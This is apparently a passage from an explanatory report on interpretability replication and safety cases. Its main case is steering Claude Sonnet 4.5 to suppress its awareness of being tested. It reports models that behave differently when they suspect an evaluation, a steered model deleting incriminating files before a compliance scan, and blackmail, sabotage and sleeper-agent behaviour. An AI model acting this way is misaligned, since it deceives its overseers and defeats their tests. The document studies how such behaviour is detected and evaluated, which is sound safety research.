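A team that fitted its map on maths problems would have concluded that refusal directions do not transfer, and would have been wrong. The explanation offered is that a linear map can translate only those parts of a direction that its training prompts cover. The researchers therefore calculated a coverage score:

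$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta S \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

Here *δ* is the direction in the first model, and *S* keeps the parts of it that vary across the map's training prompts and shrinks the rest towards zero. A score near 1 means the prompts cover almost the whole direction. Across more than 16,000 runs, those with higher scores tended to recover more of the effect. Adding sixteen harmful and sixteen harmless prompts was enough for 97% of 500 runs to recover at least 80% of the effect. Model size and family hardly mattered. For example, a direction from a Llama model with one billion parameters worked in one with 70 billion.

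This is strong evidence that a true finding can carry over, but refusal is a favourable case because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, whereas nobody trains them all to deceive in the same way. The averages also leave out models whose own direction did not work, such as Mistral-7B for refusal, so they measure how well two working directions correspond but not how often a second model has one.

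Even the models with a working direction needed different settings. In most, the refusal direction worked halfway through the network, but in Qwen2.5-72B it worked only at three quarters of the depth. The strength needed varied by a factor of eight across models. A team that copied the layer and strength from one model to another could easily have reported a failure. Some of the fragility Ronge and colleagues found may have similar causes.

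A failed replication is more informative if the second team first tests its procedure on something N is known to have, such as a refusal direction. If the procedure recovers the refusal direction but finds no deception direction, poor technique is a less likely explanation. Reviewers who had expected a true finding to replicate half the time might then raise that figure to nearly 80%. The failure would then lower their confidence in the finding to about 0.47 instead of 0.69.

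### Which parts of a finding could transfer?

The team also has to decide what would count as finding M's direction in N. Trott describes five ways in which two mechanisms might correspond and treats function as the minimum. For M's finding, this would mean that subtracting some direction in N also reduces misleading answers, wherever that direction is. Claims that the mechanisms also match in other ways, such as their position in the network, are stronger, and each can fail separately.

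Trott's most promising candidates for transfer are induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Earlier studies had found them in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and similar points in training, working with heads that attend to the previous token. Trott suggests that they are consistent because tracking repeated sequences directly helps a model predict text, which is what training rewards. Deception is an abstract human concept with no such direct link to next-token prediction, so this argument gives less reason to expect the same mechanism in every model.

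Model size can also affect whether a result replicates. In Trott's experiments with Pythia, attention to the preceding token emerged earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak in larger models. Outside researchers can often afford only a much smaller model than the original, and a replication on it could fail because the mechanism is weaker there.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

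When a finding doesn't replicate in an ordinary model, nobody can be sure there was anything to find. Model organisms remove this doubt because their makers know what they planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 of them from two open models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when the conversation turned to military matters.

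They trained each quirk in seven ways. Six used example conversations, documents conveying the quirk, or pairs of responses with one marked as preferred, each with and without unrelated data. For the seventh, they built the quirk into the data for one of the original model's training stages, which is expensive but probably closer to how an unwanted behaviour would arise by accident.

A model organism that shows its quirk more often might be easier to diagnose, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions showed it about equally often. On test prompts, nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the rate for the version with the built-in quirk. The researchers also excluded a group of submarine models from their main results because the quirk was too obvious from ordinary outputs.

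They then tried four methods of finding the quirk. One was the activation oracle, which here answered questions about activations. Another was steering with the average difference between the organism's activations and the original model's. The other two were lenses, which translate activations into words the model is inclined to produce. In the main tests, all four methods could compare the organism with the original model, an advantage that auditors often lack.

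The results varied widely despite the matched behaviour. No training method was consistently the easiest to diagnose, but the built-in quirks were often among the hardest. The researchers also trained fresh models on the outputs of existing organisms, so that the copies acquired the quirk second-hand. On average, these copies were much harder to diagnose than organisms trained directly, and copies of organisms trained on preferences were the hardest of all:

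| How the model acquired the quirk | Average accuracy of the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods | 41.1% |
| Built into the original training stage | 10.8% |
| Copied, all originals | 16.3% |
| Copied from models trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Copied from models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Copied from models trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Suppose an auditor is 80% confident that a model has a hidden quirk, and searches for it with a tool that never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the auditor's confidence should fall to about 70% if the tool's detection rate is 41.1%, but only to about 77% if the rate is 16.3%. To choose between these rates, the auditor would need to know how the model acquired the quirk, which nobody knows for a real flaw.

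Szablewski and colleagues also failed to reproduce another team's earlier finding that mixing unrelated data into the training reliably makes quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made almost no difference in four. Changing the base model or how the submarine data was generated sometimes changed which training methods were easiest to diagnose.

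Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the other differences are not just noise. But the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk, which their methods rarely detected in any version, so there was little room for variation. Their models were also small and their quirks harmless. A large model that deceives people might represent its behaviour more or less clearly than these models do.

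This problem affects successes as well as failures. A developer who validates a tool on model organisms, as in Anthropic's sketch, may learn mainly how the tool performs on models trained that way.

### A different tool on the same model

Many replications on another model also use a different tool, which makes a failure even harder to interpret. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how changing the tool alone can affect a result. It examines how GPT-2 small, the model used in the original research, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found individual MLP units that raise the scores of years after the one in the prompt and lower the scores of years before it.

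Goodfire's researchers used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature helps predict the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later layer. They built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the most influential features, and tested them on about 100 versions of the prompt with different years.

The new tool found much of the old mechanism. The most influential group of features promoted larger numbers, and one of them also responded to a later date in Roman numerals. But some of these features depended much less on the year in the prompt than the original units did. One promoted 62 even when the war had started in 1790. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711, so it acted more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, promoted smaller numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

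Goodfire considers the replication a success for the tool but does not know why these differences arose. Selecting the features with a single prompt may have included irrelevant ones. The scoring method also treats each feature in isolation, although features interact in the full model. If the researchers had also used another model, they might have attributed the differences to the model.

When several things change at once, a successful replication is easier to interpret than a failed one. *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* describes a replication of a method for finding features connected with a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when it encounters a trigger. The models, the data and the way of learning the dictionary all differed from those in the original study. Features that changed a lot in response to both the new training and the new data were still frequently relevant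 to the sleeper agent's behaviour. The researchers took this as a sign that the method is robust. The test was small and the judgement is their own, but the result would be surprising if the original finding had depended on one model or one dictionary.

### When a negative result does not hold up

Researchers can give a negative result too much weight as well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared ways of making two open Gemma models write about 500 concepts. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for whether it included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and read fluently (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

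$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept earns nothing. The researchers also tested how well each method detected the concepts in text:

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | – |
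| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive at either task. But the detection results in the last two rows suggest a problem with the labels. Using labelled examples to choose a feature improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAEs did contain features that detected the concepts well. Steering did not improve, so better labels for detection were not enough by themselves. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automated labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss abstract ideas, which explains at least part of the poor performance.

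In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed how they selected and labelled the features. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each SAE feature was active in each post and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. They dropped rare tags and features with little apparent effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. For each match, they chose the steering strength that worked best and scored it on separate responses.

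On several forums, the SAE features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original study, though still below prompting. The method also worked in a layer the researchers had not used to develop it. When they tested 100 random features with the old labels, they got roughly the same low scores as Wu and colleagues. The original measurement therefore replicated, but the results did not support the interpretation that SAEs are inherently poor at steering.

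The comparison still favours SAEs somewhat. Keeping the 50 best matches selects for popular topics that the SAE happens to represent well, while the original study sampled from a long list of existing labels. Prompting also scored better on the new topics, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier topics cannot explain the whole result, because the SAE features introduced the topic almost as well as prompting did, while features with the old labels did not.

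They also suggest that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for every feature. But Wu and colleagues report choosing the best strength for each concept, so the choice of strength probably explains less of the difference than the selection and labelling do.

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* reports a similar result for Llama 3.1. Careful steering with one well-chosen feature worked better than the original study would suggest, and adding more features on the same subject helped very little. A plain instruction in the system prompt still worked better than steering, so the original conclusion about prompting has held up well. A developer should still expect poor results from a feature chosen only by its automated label, but not from every SAE feature.

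### Several failures and a shared cause

Google DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority after several failures. One of the researchers explained that their disappointing test on harmful intent would not have changed their mind so much by itself. That test asked whether probes built on SAE features would do better than ordinary probes on inputs unlike their training data. SAEs had also done badly on other difficult probing tasks and in attempts to make models forget information. They missed some concepts and detected others unreliably. The few successes seemed contrived, or only suggested hypotheses that other methods then had to test.

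By Bayes' rule, such a series can be persuasive even when no single failure is. Suppose again that a claim starts at 0.8, that a true claim would pass each test half the time, and that a false one would pass 10% of the time. One failure lowers confidence to 0.69, a second to 0.55 and a third to 0.41. These figures assume that the tests are independent. If all three failed because the researchers had used the same badly trained SAE, confidence should stay close to 0.69 after the second and third failures.

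The failures count more against the claim that SAE features are useful than against the claim that they are accurate. A researcher outside the DeepMind team objected that even a perfect SAE might not have produced better probes, because a probe that depends on only a few concepts does not necessarily cope better with unfamiliar inputs. On this view, the test was weak evidence about whether SAEs break activations down into the right concepts. The DeepMind researcher replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks that matter, and that detecting harmful intent is one of them.

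The negative results in this section are not fully independent either. Ronge and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both took feature labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs with automated labels. They studied different models with different SAEs, but poor labels could explain part of both results, so a reviewer who counted them as two separate failures of SAEs could be partly double-counting.

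## A worked case: suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios, each with an opportunity to do something seriously wrong. The model never did, but in more than 80% of its responses it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. This made the good result hard to interpret, because the model might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic tried to resolve this by suppressing the suspicion inside the model. Other researchers have since tried the method on other models, with mixed results.

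### From steering to deployment in four premises

A developer who wants to use such an experiment as safety evidence needs four premises:

1. The model may behave well in tests because it suspects a test.
2. Certain vectors in its activations represent this suspicion, and subtracting them removes it.
3. Subtracting them changes nothing else that affects how well the model behaves.
4. A model that does not suspect a test behaves as it would in deployment.

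If all four hold, the model's behaviour under steering indicates how it will behave in deployment. If the steered model misbehaves more than it did in the ordinary tests, those tests made it look too safe. If it behaves just as well, the developer has some reason to trust them.

Either result can occur when steering doesn't work as assumed. Steering could damage the model's judgement and so increase misbehaviour, even if suspicion of a test had never restrained the model. It could also stop the model from mentioning tests without removing the suspicion, leaving the good behaviour in place.

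Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness, and that only more realistic tests could show how it would behave in real use. A safety case that cites steered behaviour as evidence of how the model will behave once deployed makes a stronger claim, which depends on all four premises.

### Fourteen vectors

Ten of the vectors were SAE features. Four of these had become more active on tests of misbehaviour as training progressed. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The researchers found the other six less systematically, for example by looking at which features were active when the model said it was being tested. One of these six was labelled "living in a simulation or dream".

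The remaining four vectors came from contrastive pairs, which are two short texts that differ in the respect the researcher cares about. The researchers recorded the model's activations *h* on the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other:

$$v = h(\text{positive text}) - h(\text{negative text})$$

| Vector | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional or real | Introduces a fictional scenario | Introduces a real scenario |
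| Hypothetical or current | Introduces a hypothetical situation | Introduces the current situation |
| Testing or conversation | An AI is undergoing testing in a simulated conversation | An AI is having a conversation with a user |
| Testing or nothing | The assistant is undergoing testing, followed by a greeting | The greeting alone |

During each test, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a multiple of one vector from the activations at every token. They chose the multiple by hand, looking for the largest visible effect that did not make the model incoherent, and excluded garbled responses. Anthropic acknowledges that it needs a more systematic method.

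### What the steered model did

All 14 vectors made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention testing less often in the 100 scenarios. Some of them also made it misbehave:

| Scenarios | Mentions a test, no steering | Misbehaves, no steering | Misbehaves, vector subtracted | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
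| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In one of the 100 scenarios, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been passing the company's proprietary techniques to students. An upcoming compliance scan could reveal this, but a maintenance window lets the assistant delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. Without steering, the model refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. When the researchers subtracted the "testing or conversation" vector, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

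Anthropic took this as a hint that the original refusal had depended on a suspicion the model never wrote down. But the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, and the unsteered model usually has that discussion when it misbehaves. The researchers acknowledged that steering might simply have degraded the model's reasoning.

They also steered the model in 50 longer audits, in which another AI model acted out a situation over many turns. Several vectors made the model's behaviour more concerning, mostly because it went along with harmful instructions. In one audit it trained a system on private user data while noting that this violated the rules. No vector made the model score worse than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

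A version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training was easier to push into misbehaviour. In the 100 scenarios, some vectors made it misbehave more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that later training had improved the model in ways that did not depend on its recognising tests.

In a further analysis without steering, the researchers collected ten responses from the earlier version to each of the 100 prompts and examined only those that did not mention a test. The activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted, weakly but better than chance, which of these responses were misaligned. This is modest evidence that the features matter in ordinary operation, and objections to the steering do not apply to it.

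The steering result soon circulated outside the company. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research praised the graph of the results and described how steering moved the new model's behaviour towards the older one's.

### A control built like the vector it tests

As a control, Anthropic subtracted ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the features under study. This reduced the model's talk of being tested by less and caused no misaligned actions. In the longer audits, the strongest effects of the studied features were well outside the range that random features produced. These results count against the simplest objection, that any intervention of that size makes the model misbehave.

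With only ten controls, a vector that beats them all has a *p* of 1/11, or about 0.09, by the formula given earlier for comparing a trained network with randomised copies. Several vectors that all beat the same ten are harder to dismiss, but some of them increased misbehaviour by only one or two cases in 100.

The four contrastive vectors are a bigger problem because the random features are not a matching control for them. The researchers did not scale these vectors to a common length. They also built them differently from the random features, by taking the difference between two texts' activations, which contains everything that distinguishes the texts. The "testing or nothing" vector, for example, may partly represent the presence of an instruction before the greeting. A contrastive vector also follows a direction in which activations differ between two real texts, so later layers may respond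 to it more strongly than to a random feature unrelated to the scenario.

A better control is another contrastive vector, built in the same way from texts that have nothing to do with testing. A researcher might subtract the activations on a sentence about bread from those on a sentence about soup, scale the result to the same length, and steer with that. The effect that belongs to test awareness is then the difference between the two rates of misbehaviour:

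$$\text{specific effect} = r_{\text{awareness vector}} - \bar{r}_{\text{unrelated vectors}}$$

Suppose a model blackmails someone in 10% of trials without steering and in 25% with an awareness vector subtracted. The difference is 15 percentage points, but if unrelated vectors raise the rate to 24% on average, only one of those points is left to attribute to test awareness. The spread among unrelated vectors matters too, since one might leave the rate at 10% while another raises it to 40%.

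Anthropic does not report a control of this kind for Sonnet 4.5. It could easily add one by building a few dozen more vectors and rerunning the same prompts.

### The attempt on GLM-5

In 2026, the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open model released that February. The team used a well-known test scenario in which a model can blackmail someone.

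According to second-hand accounts, vectors from unrelated text pairs changed the blackmail rate as much as the vectors meant to suppress test awareness. A reviewer should treat this result as unconfirmed until they have checked the rates and the number of control vectors, since both are needed to judge how close the match was. The implications are still worth working out, because a developer could get the same result from its own model.

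It would weaken the third premise, that subtracting the vectors changes nothing else that matters. If a vector about soup and bread changes the blackmail rate as much as a vector about testing, then the change is no evidence that test awareness had been keeping the model from blackmail. The two vectors might still work differently, with only the testing vector acting through awareness, but the experiment could no longer distinguish that effect from a general disturbance to the model.

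The unrelated vectors would weaken the second premise only if they also made the model stop recognising tests. A team should therefore measure both outcomes for every control. In Anthropic's experiment, even the random features somewhat reduced talk of testing, so part of the reduction was not specific to the chosen vectors.

A defender of the original finding can reply that GLM-5 and Claude are different models. This is a good reply if the question is how large the effect is, since a failed replication on another model is weaker evidence the more the models differ. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) provides direct evidence that models vary in how they respond to such steering. Steering several open models towards and away from test awareness changed how readily they complied with harmful requests, but the size and even the direction of the change depended on the model.

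The reply is less convincing as a defence of the missing control. If unrelated vectors can produce the effect in one large model, a reviewer needs some reason to believe they would not do so in another. Anthropic's random features provide part of that reason for the ten SAE vectors, but much less of it for the four contrastive vectors, one of which led to the deleted files.

### Other vectors on other models

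*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, gives more detail on how the vectors transfer. The researchers surveyed open models on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave and found that most rarely mentioned being tested. They then tried nine contrastive strategies on Kimi-K2.5, which mentioned it most often of the models surveyed. Four of the nine strategies came from Anthropic's system cards.

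Only one of those four, the contrast between fiction and reality, worked on Kimi-K2.5, and it changed awareness and harmfulness together. Anthropic had considered what it called an uninteresting explanation for its own vectors, that a vector might mix "this is a test" with "behave ethically", so that subtracting it removes some of both. The company thought this unlikely because its texts do not mention good or bad behaviour and its features did not seem to represent ethics. The Kimi-K2.5 result weakens that defence, at least for the contrast between fiction and reality, because two neutral sentences still produced a vector tied to harmfulness.

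The same study also tried a new strategy, called a nudge, that could raise or lower Kimi-K2.5's awareness of being tested. Harm fell at every strength the researchers tried, whichever way awareness moved, so awareness alone cannot explain the change. The researchers suggest that this vector captures how the model represents talking about tests, not harmfulness itself.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested may also involve more than one belief. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector made from 270 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a human or an automated system would grade the answer. The researchers used this vector to steer Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. In scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, the model behaved worse when steered towards the automated grader and better when steered towards the human one. In the blackmail scenario,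 the only effect was a slight improvement when they steered towards the automated grader.

A model that expects an automated grader also expects an evaluation, yet in two of these scenarios that expectation was associated with worse behaviour. Anthropic's experiment would suggest the opposite if every belief about testing had the same effect. A reader who followed up on the work in the comments proposed that the vectors share a component representing the presence of some grader. That reader also tried a random vector, which barely changed the model's scores on personality measures, but a random direction is the weaker kind of control for the same reasons as in Anthropic's experiment.

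*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, another ICML paper, separates two suspicions that Qwen3-32B expressed in its reasoning. One was that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and the other was that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it expressed the first suspicion, depending on the steering. A vector that suppresses one suspicion more than the other could therefore change how often the model complies, even if the model still suspects a test just as often. Measuring only the overall rate of "evaluation awareness" before and after steering would not reveal this.

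### A model with a known difference between tests and deployment

Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tried steering on a model organism, so they knew which deployment behaviour the steering should restore. They trained the model to add type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. The training began with documents describing the model as having this habit, which was meant to resemble how such behaviour might arise naturally.

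They then built a steering vector from the model as it was before this extra training and applied it to the trained model. The steering made the model write code during evaluations as it did in deployment. Because the vector came from the earlier model, it could not have encoded the behaviour the researchers had trained in. It must have relied on a representation of testing, or of something close to it, that existed before that training.

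*Tim Hua's Shortform*, which discusses several such model organisms, adds that the team could also steer in the opposite direction and make a model show its evaluation behaviour on deployment prompts. This is the most useful detail for the dispute about controls, because a general disturbance might make a model careless enough to leave out type hints, but it would be unlikely to make the model add them when the researchers reversed the steering direction.

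The experiment therefore supports the second and third premises in one kind of model. It shows that steering against test awareness can recover deployment behaviour when a model behaves differently under test, but not that Anthropic's particular vectors did so in Claude. Type hints are also harmless and easy to switch on or off, whereas declining to blackmail someone may depend on many things that a vector could disturb. The experiments with planted quirks also showed that the way researchers train a model organism can affect how easily a method works on it.

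### When the model stops mentioning tests

The second premise is about the model's suspicion that it is being evaluated, but researchers usually measure how often the model says so. They have another language model read the transcripts and count these statements. All of Anthropic's vectors lowered this count. It is harder to establish whether they also lowered the suspicion.

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (ICML 2026), Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to use more type hints in tests than in deployment, much like the one Hua and colleagues had built. They used resampling instead of steering, regenerating parts of the model's written reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. In their main model, based on Nemotron, type hints were still 7.0% more common in evaluation than in matched deployment prompts. In a smaller Qwen3.5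 model, the remaining gap was 65.3%.

So a model can say nothing about being tested and still behave as if it were. Fewer mentions of testing are therefore not enough to show that steering has removed the model's suspicion. But Montoya and colleagues changed the text, not the activations, so their result does not show that steering leaves the suspicion intact.

The Kimi-K2.5 researchers found something similar with their own model organism. They split the usual steering direction into one part for recognising the situation and another for choosing how to act. When they steered with the first part, the model behaved more as it did in tests, but its talk of testing did not increase to match. They also found that voicing the suspicion of being tested reinforced the change in behaviour. The model's talk of testing and its behaviour are therefore connected, but one is not a reliable measure of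 the other.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) make the same point about system cards in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. Recent system cards report that models mention tests less often than their predecessors, which could mean that the newer models recognise fewer tests or that they recognise them silently. To give researchers something to check their methods against, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a marker in its final answer when it recognises an evaluation, while keeping both the marker and any mention of the test out of its reasoning. Describing the situation as an evaluation in the system prompt strongly affected how often the marker appeared, which suggests that the marker largely tracks whether the model recognises an evaluation. A team could steer this model and see whether the marker disappears along with mentions of the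 test.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and got a different result. Hua's *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the company steered with SAE features and contrastive pairs, including some from his team's paper. The model mentioned tests less often, but its rate of misaligned behaviour hardly changed. The researchers also steered in tests where the model had not mentioned being tested, in case it had suspected it without saying so.

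Hua suggests that Opus 4.5's good behavior depended less on the thought that it was being tested. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling the scenarios later used to test it, but left such prompts out for Opus 4.5 and instead trained it on conversations in which a user's problem had a convenient but unethical solution. Hua is not very confident in this explanation, and the new training did not make Opus 4.5 mention tests less often than Sonnet 4.5.

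The same result would follow if steering had stopped the model from talking about tests without removing its suspicion. Hua would have been more reassured if steering had eliminated mentions of testing. He thought Anthropic, which had steered only the middle layer, might achieve this by steering several layers at once. A commenter objected that the vectors might also suppress the model's willingness to say something controversial, in which case zero mentions would prove little. Hua replied that the suspicion and the mentions should both decrease if the vector comes from contrasting descriptions of the situation rather than from examples of the model talking about tests.

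A third possibility is that the vectors disturbed Sonnet 4.5 in some general way, and disturbed Opus 4.5 less. Applying unrelated contrastive vectors to both models would help distinguish this from Hua's explanation. If the unrelated vectors also increased misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 but not in Opus 4.5, the difference between the two models would be weak evidence about test awareness.

By Opus 4.6, Anthropic was also using steering to check its capability tests, as in the biology questions described earlier. There, too, the reassuring result was that little changed. How reassuring that is depends on how strong the evidence is that steering removed the model's suspicion, so the second premise has become more important as the effects have become smaller.

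### What survives the challenge

Suppose someone confirms the GLM-5 result and then finds the same thing in Claude. The measured rates for Sonnet 4.5 would still be correct, and the transcripts would still show that the model mentioned tests in most of the 100 scenarios. The first premise would therefore remain a concern, and the case for more realistic tests would be as strong as before.

The finding that no vector made the final model behave worse than Sonnet 4 would also stand. As a stress test, it would be mildly reassuring evidence that the model's good behaviour withstood a range of disturbances of a certain strength, but it would no longer indicate how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

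Even flawless controls would leave the fourth premise open. Nobody subtracts vectors from a model's activations in ordinary use, so a model that noticed the steering would have a new reason to suspect a test. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that researchers can train models to detect steering. Because those models were specially trained to do so, the result is not evidence that Claude noticed the steering in Anthropic's experiments.

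Researchers can also study this question without steering vectors, by making the test resemble real deployment instead of changing the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool for doing this. In these tests, AISI found no research sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5. This evidence has a weakness too, because a model might still recognise the imitation. But it doesn't depend on whether the steering vectors in the Claude system cards represent test awareness.

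## How the loss of one finding propagates

If the GLM-5 result also held for Claude, a reviewer would have to work out which other claims relied on Anthropic's steering experiment. Safety engineers have rules for doing this. The outcome depends on whether the failure shows that a claim is false or only removes a reason to believe it.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting defeaters. The usual example is an object that looks red. If a reliable person who has seen the object in daylight tells you it is white, you have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the object isn't red. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the object, you have an undercutting defeater. A white object would look red under that lamp too, so you can no longer judge the object's colour from its appearance, though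 it may still be red.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies the same distinction to safety cases. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) divides it further, using "undermining" for reasons to distrust the evidence and "undercutting" for flaws in the inference from the evidence to the claim. A bug in the script that counts misleading answers would be undermining. The claim loses its support in both cases, and the broader sense of "undercutting" covers both.

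Most of the interpretability failures described so far are undercutting. When a probe for sentiment works about as well on a randomised network, its accuracy is no longer evidence that the trained network computes sentiment, though the trained network may still do so. Similarly, if a vector about soup and bread lowered M's rate of misleading answers from 40% to 10%, as the supposed deception direction did, that would undercut the claim that the direction represents deception. Catching M in a lie while the direction is inactive would rebut a different claim, that M cannot deceive without activating it.

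The difference also shows up in a measure of evidence that Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) recommend in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*:

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

*E* is the evidence and *C* the claim. Suppose reviewers think the drop to 10% was 80% likely if the direction represents deception and 10% likely if it doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 8, and its base-10 logarithm is about 0.9. If further control vectors show that the drop was 80% likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0, so the evidence no longer favours either side. The measure would become strongly negative only if reviewers had evidence that is much more likely when the claim is false.

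### When a claim becomes unsupported, and when it becomes false

Bloomfield and colleagues developed their rules for Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Its founding manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), requires developers to search systematically for defeaters and to resolve each one by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

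Each claim in the argument is true, false or unsupported. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported unless the developer has justified it as an assumption. A claim that rests on subclaims is true if all of them and its side claim are true, and unsupported otherwise. The side claim states a condition that the inference needs, for instance that the list of subclaims is complete.

A defeater can override these values. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish an exploratory defeater, which gives some reason to question part of the argument, from an exact defeater, which is the precise negation of a claim:

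| Situation | Value of the affected claim |
|---|---|
| Someone has raised a doubt that nobody has investigated | Unsupported |
| An investigation confirms an exploratory defeater | Unsupported |
| An investigation confirms an exact defeater | False |
| The evidence strongly contradicts the claim it was meant to support | False |
| An investigation refutes an exploratory defeater | The same as before anyone raised it |

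A confirmed undercutting defeater leaves a claim unsupported. A rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false only if the defeater is the claim's exact negation or strong evidence against it.

The first row is strict. If a reviewer attached the second-hand report about GLM-5 to a claim in a safety case, that claim would become unsupported before anyone had checked the rates or the number of control vectors. Barrett and colleagues point out that a claim remains unsupported if an investigation can neither confirm nor refute a defeater. The strictness makes sense because reviewers otherwise assume that each step is sound and could easily overlook an open doubt. A developer can also accept a doubt as a residual risk, but has to show that the risk is small enough to tolerate.

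Once a claim is unsupported, so is every claim above it, up to the top of the argument. A false premise also leaves the claim above it unsupported, but does not show that claim to be false. For example, suppose we argue that if the monitor catches every lie M tells, and the monitor flagged nothing, then M did not lie. Learning that the monitor misses some lies does not show that M lied, and concluding that it did would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

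For the same reason, an unsupported safety claim does not show that the system is dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a newly installed electric light. The electrician argues that the light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring are OK. A reviewer objects that this shows only that the light works now, not that it will keep working. The top claim is now unsupported, although nobody has found anything wrong with the light. The electrician has to extend the argument to cover future failures.

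The meaning of "unsupported" also depends on how the top claim is worded. Calling "the system is safe" unsupported leaves open whether it is true, but calling "this argument establishes that the system is safe" unsupported effectively means it is false. In either case, a decision-maker might have to block a release without any evidence of danger, because the burden of proof is on the developer.

These labels show which parts of an argument a failed finding affects, but not how much it weakens them, and they can exaggerate the effect. If a developer offers two separate arguments for one claim, Bloomfield and colleagues require both to hold, because otherwise the developer could finish one and neglect the other. For example, if the SAE feature for Russia in the Opus 4.6 audit turned out to be meaningless, the explanation of the language switching would formally count as unsupported until someone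 removed the feature from the argument, even though the evidence from the faulty training data would be as strong as before.

### The arithmetic of three premises

Assigning numbers to the premises gives a better idea of how much is lost. Suppose the case for M has three premises: the direction represents deception, M cannot deceive without activating it, and the tests resemble real use. Call them *A*, *B* and *C*. The probability that all three are true is

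$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

If the premises are independent, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the others, this simplifies to the product formula:

$$\text{confidence} = P(A) \times P(B) \times P(C)$$

The sum-of-doubts formula starts from the ways in which the argument could fail. The doubt about a premise is 1 minus the confidence in it. At least one premise has to be false for the argument to fail, and the probability of that cannot exceed the sum of the three doubts. So

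$$\text{confidence} \geq 1 - \big[(1 - P(A)) + (1 - P(B)) + (1 - P(C))\big]$$

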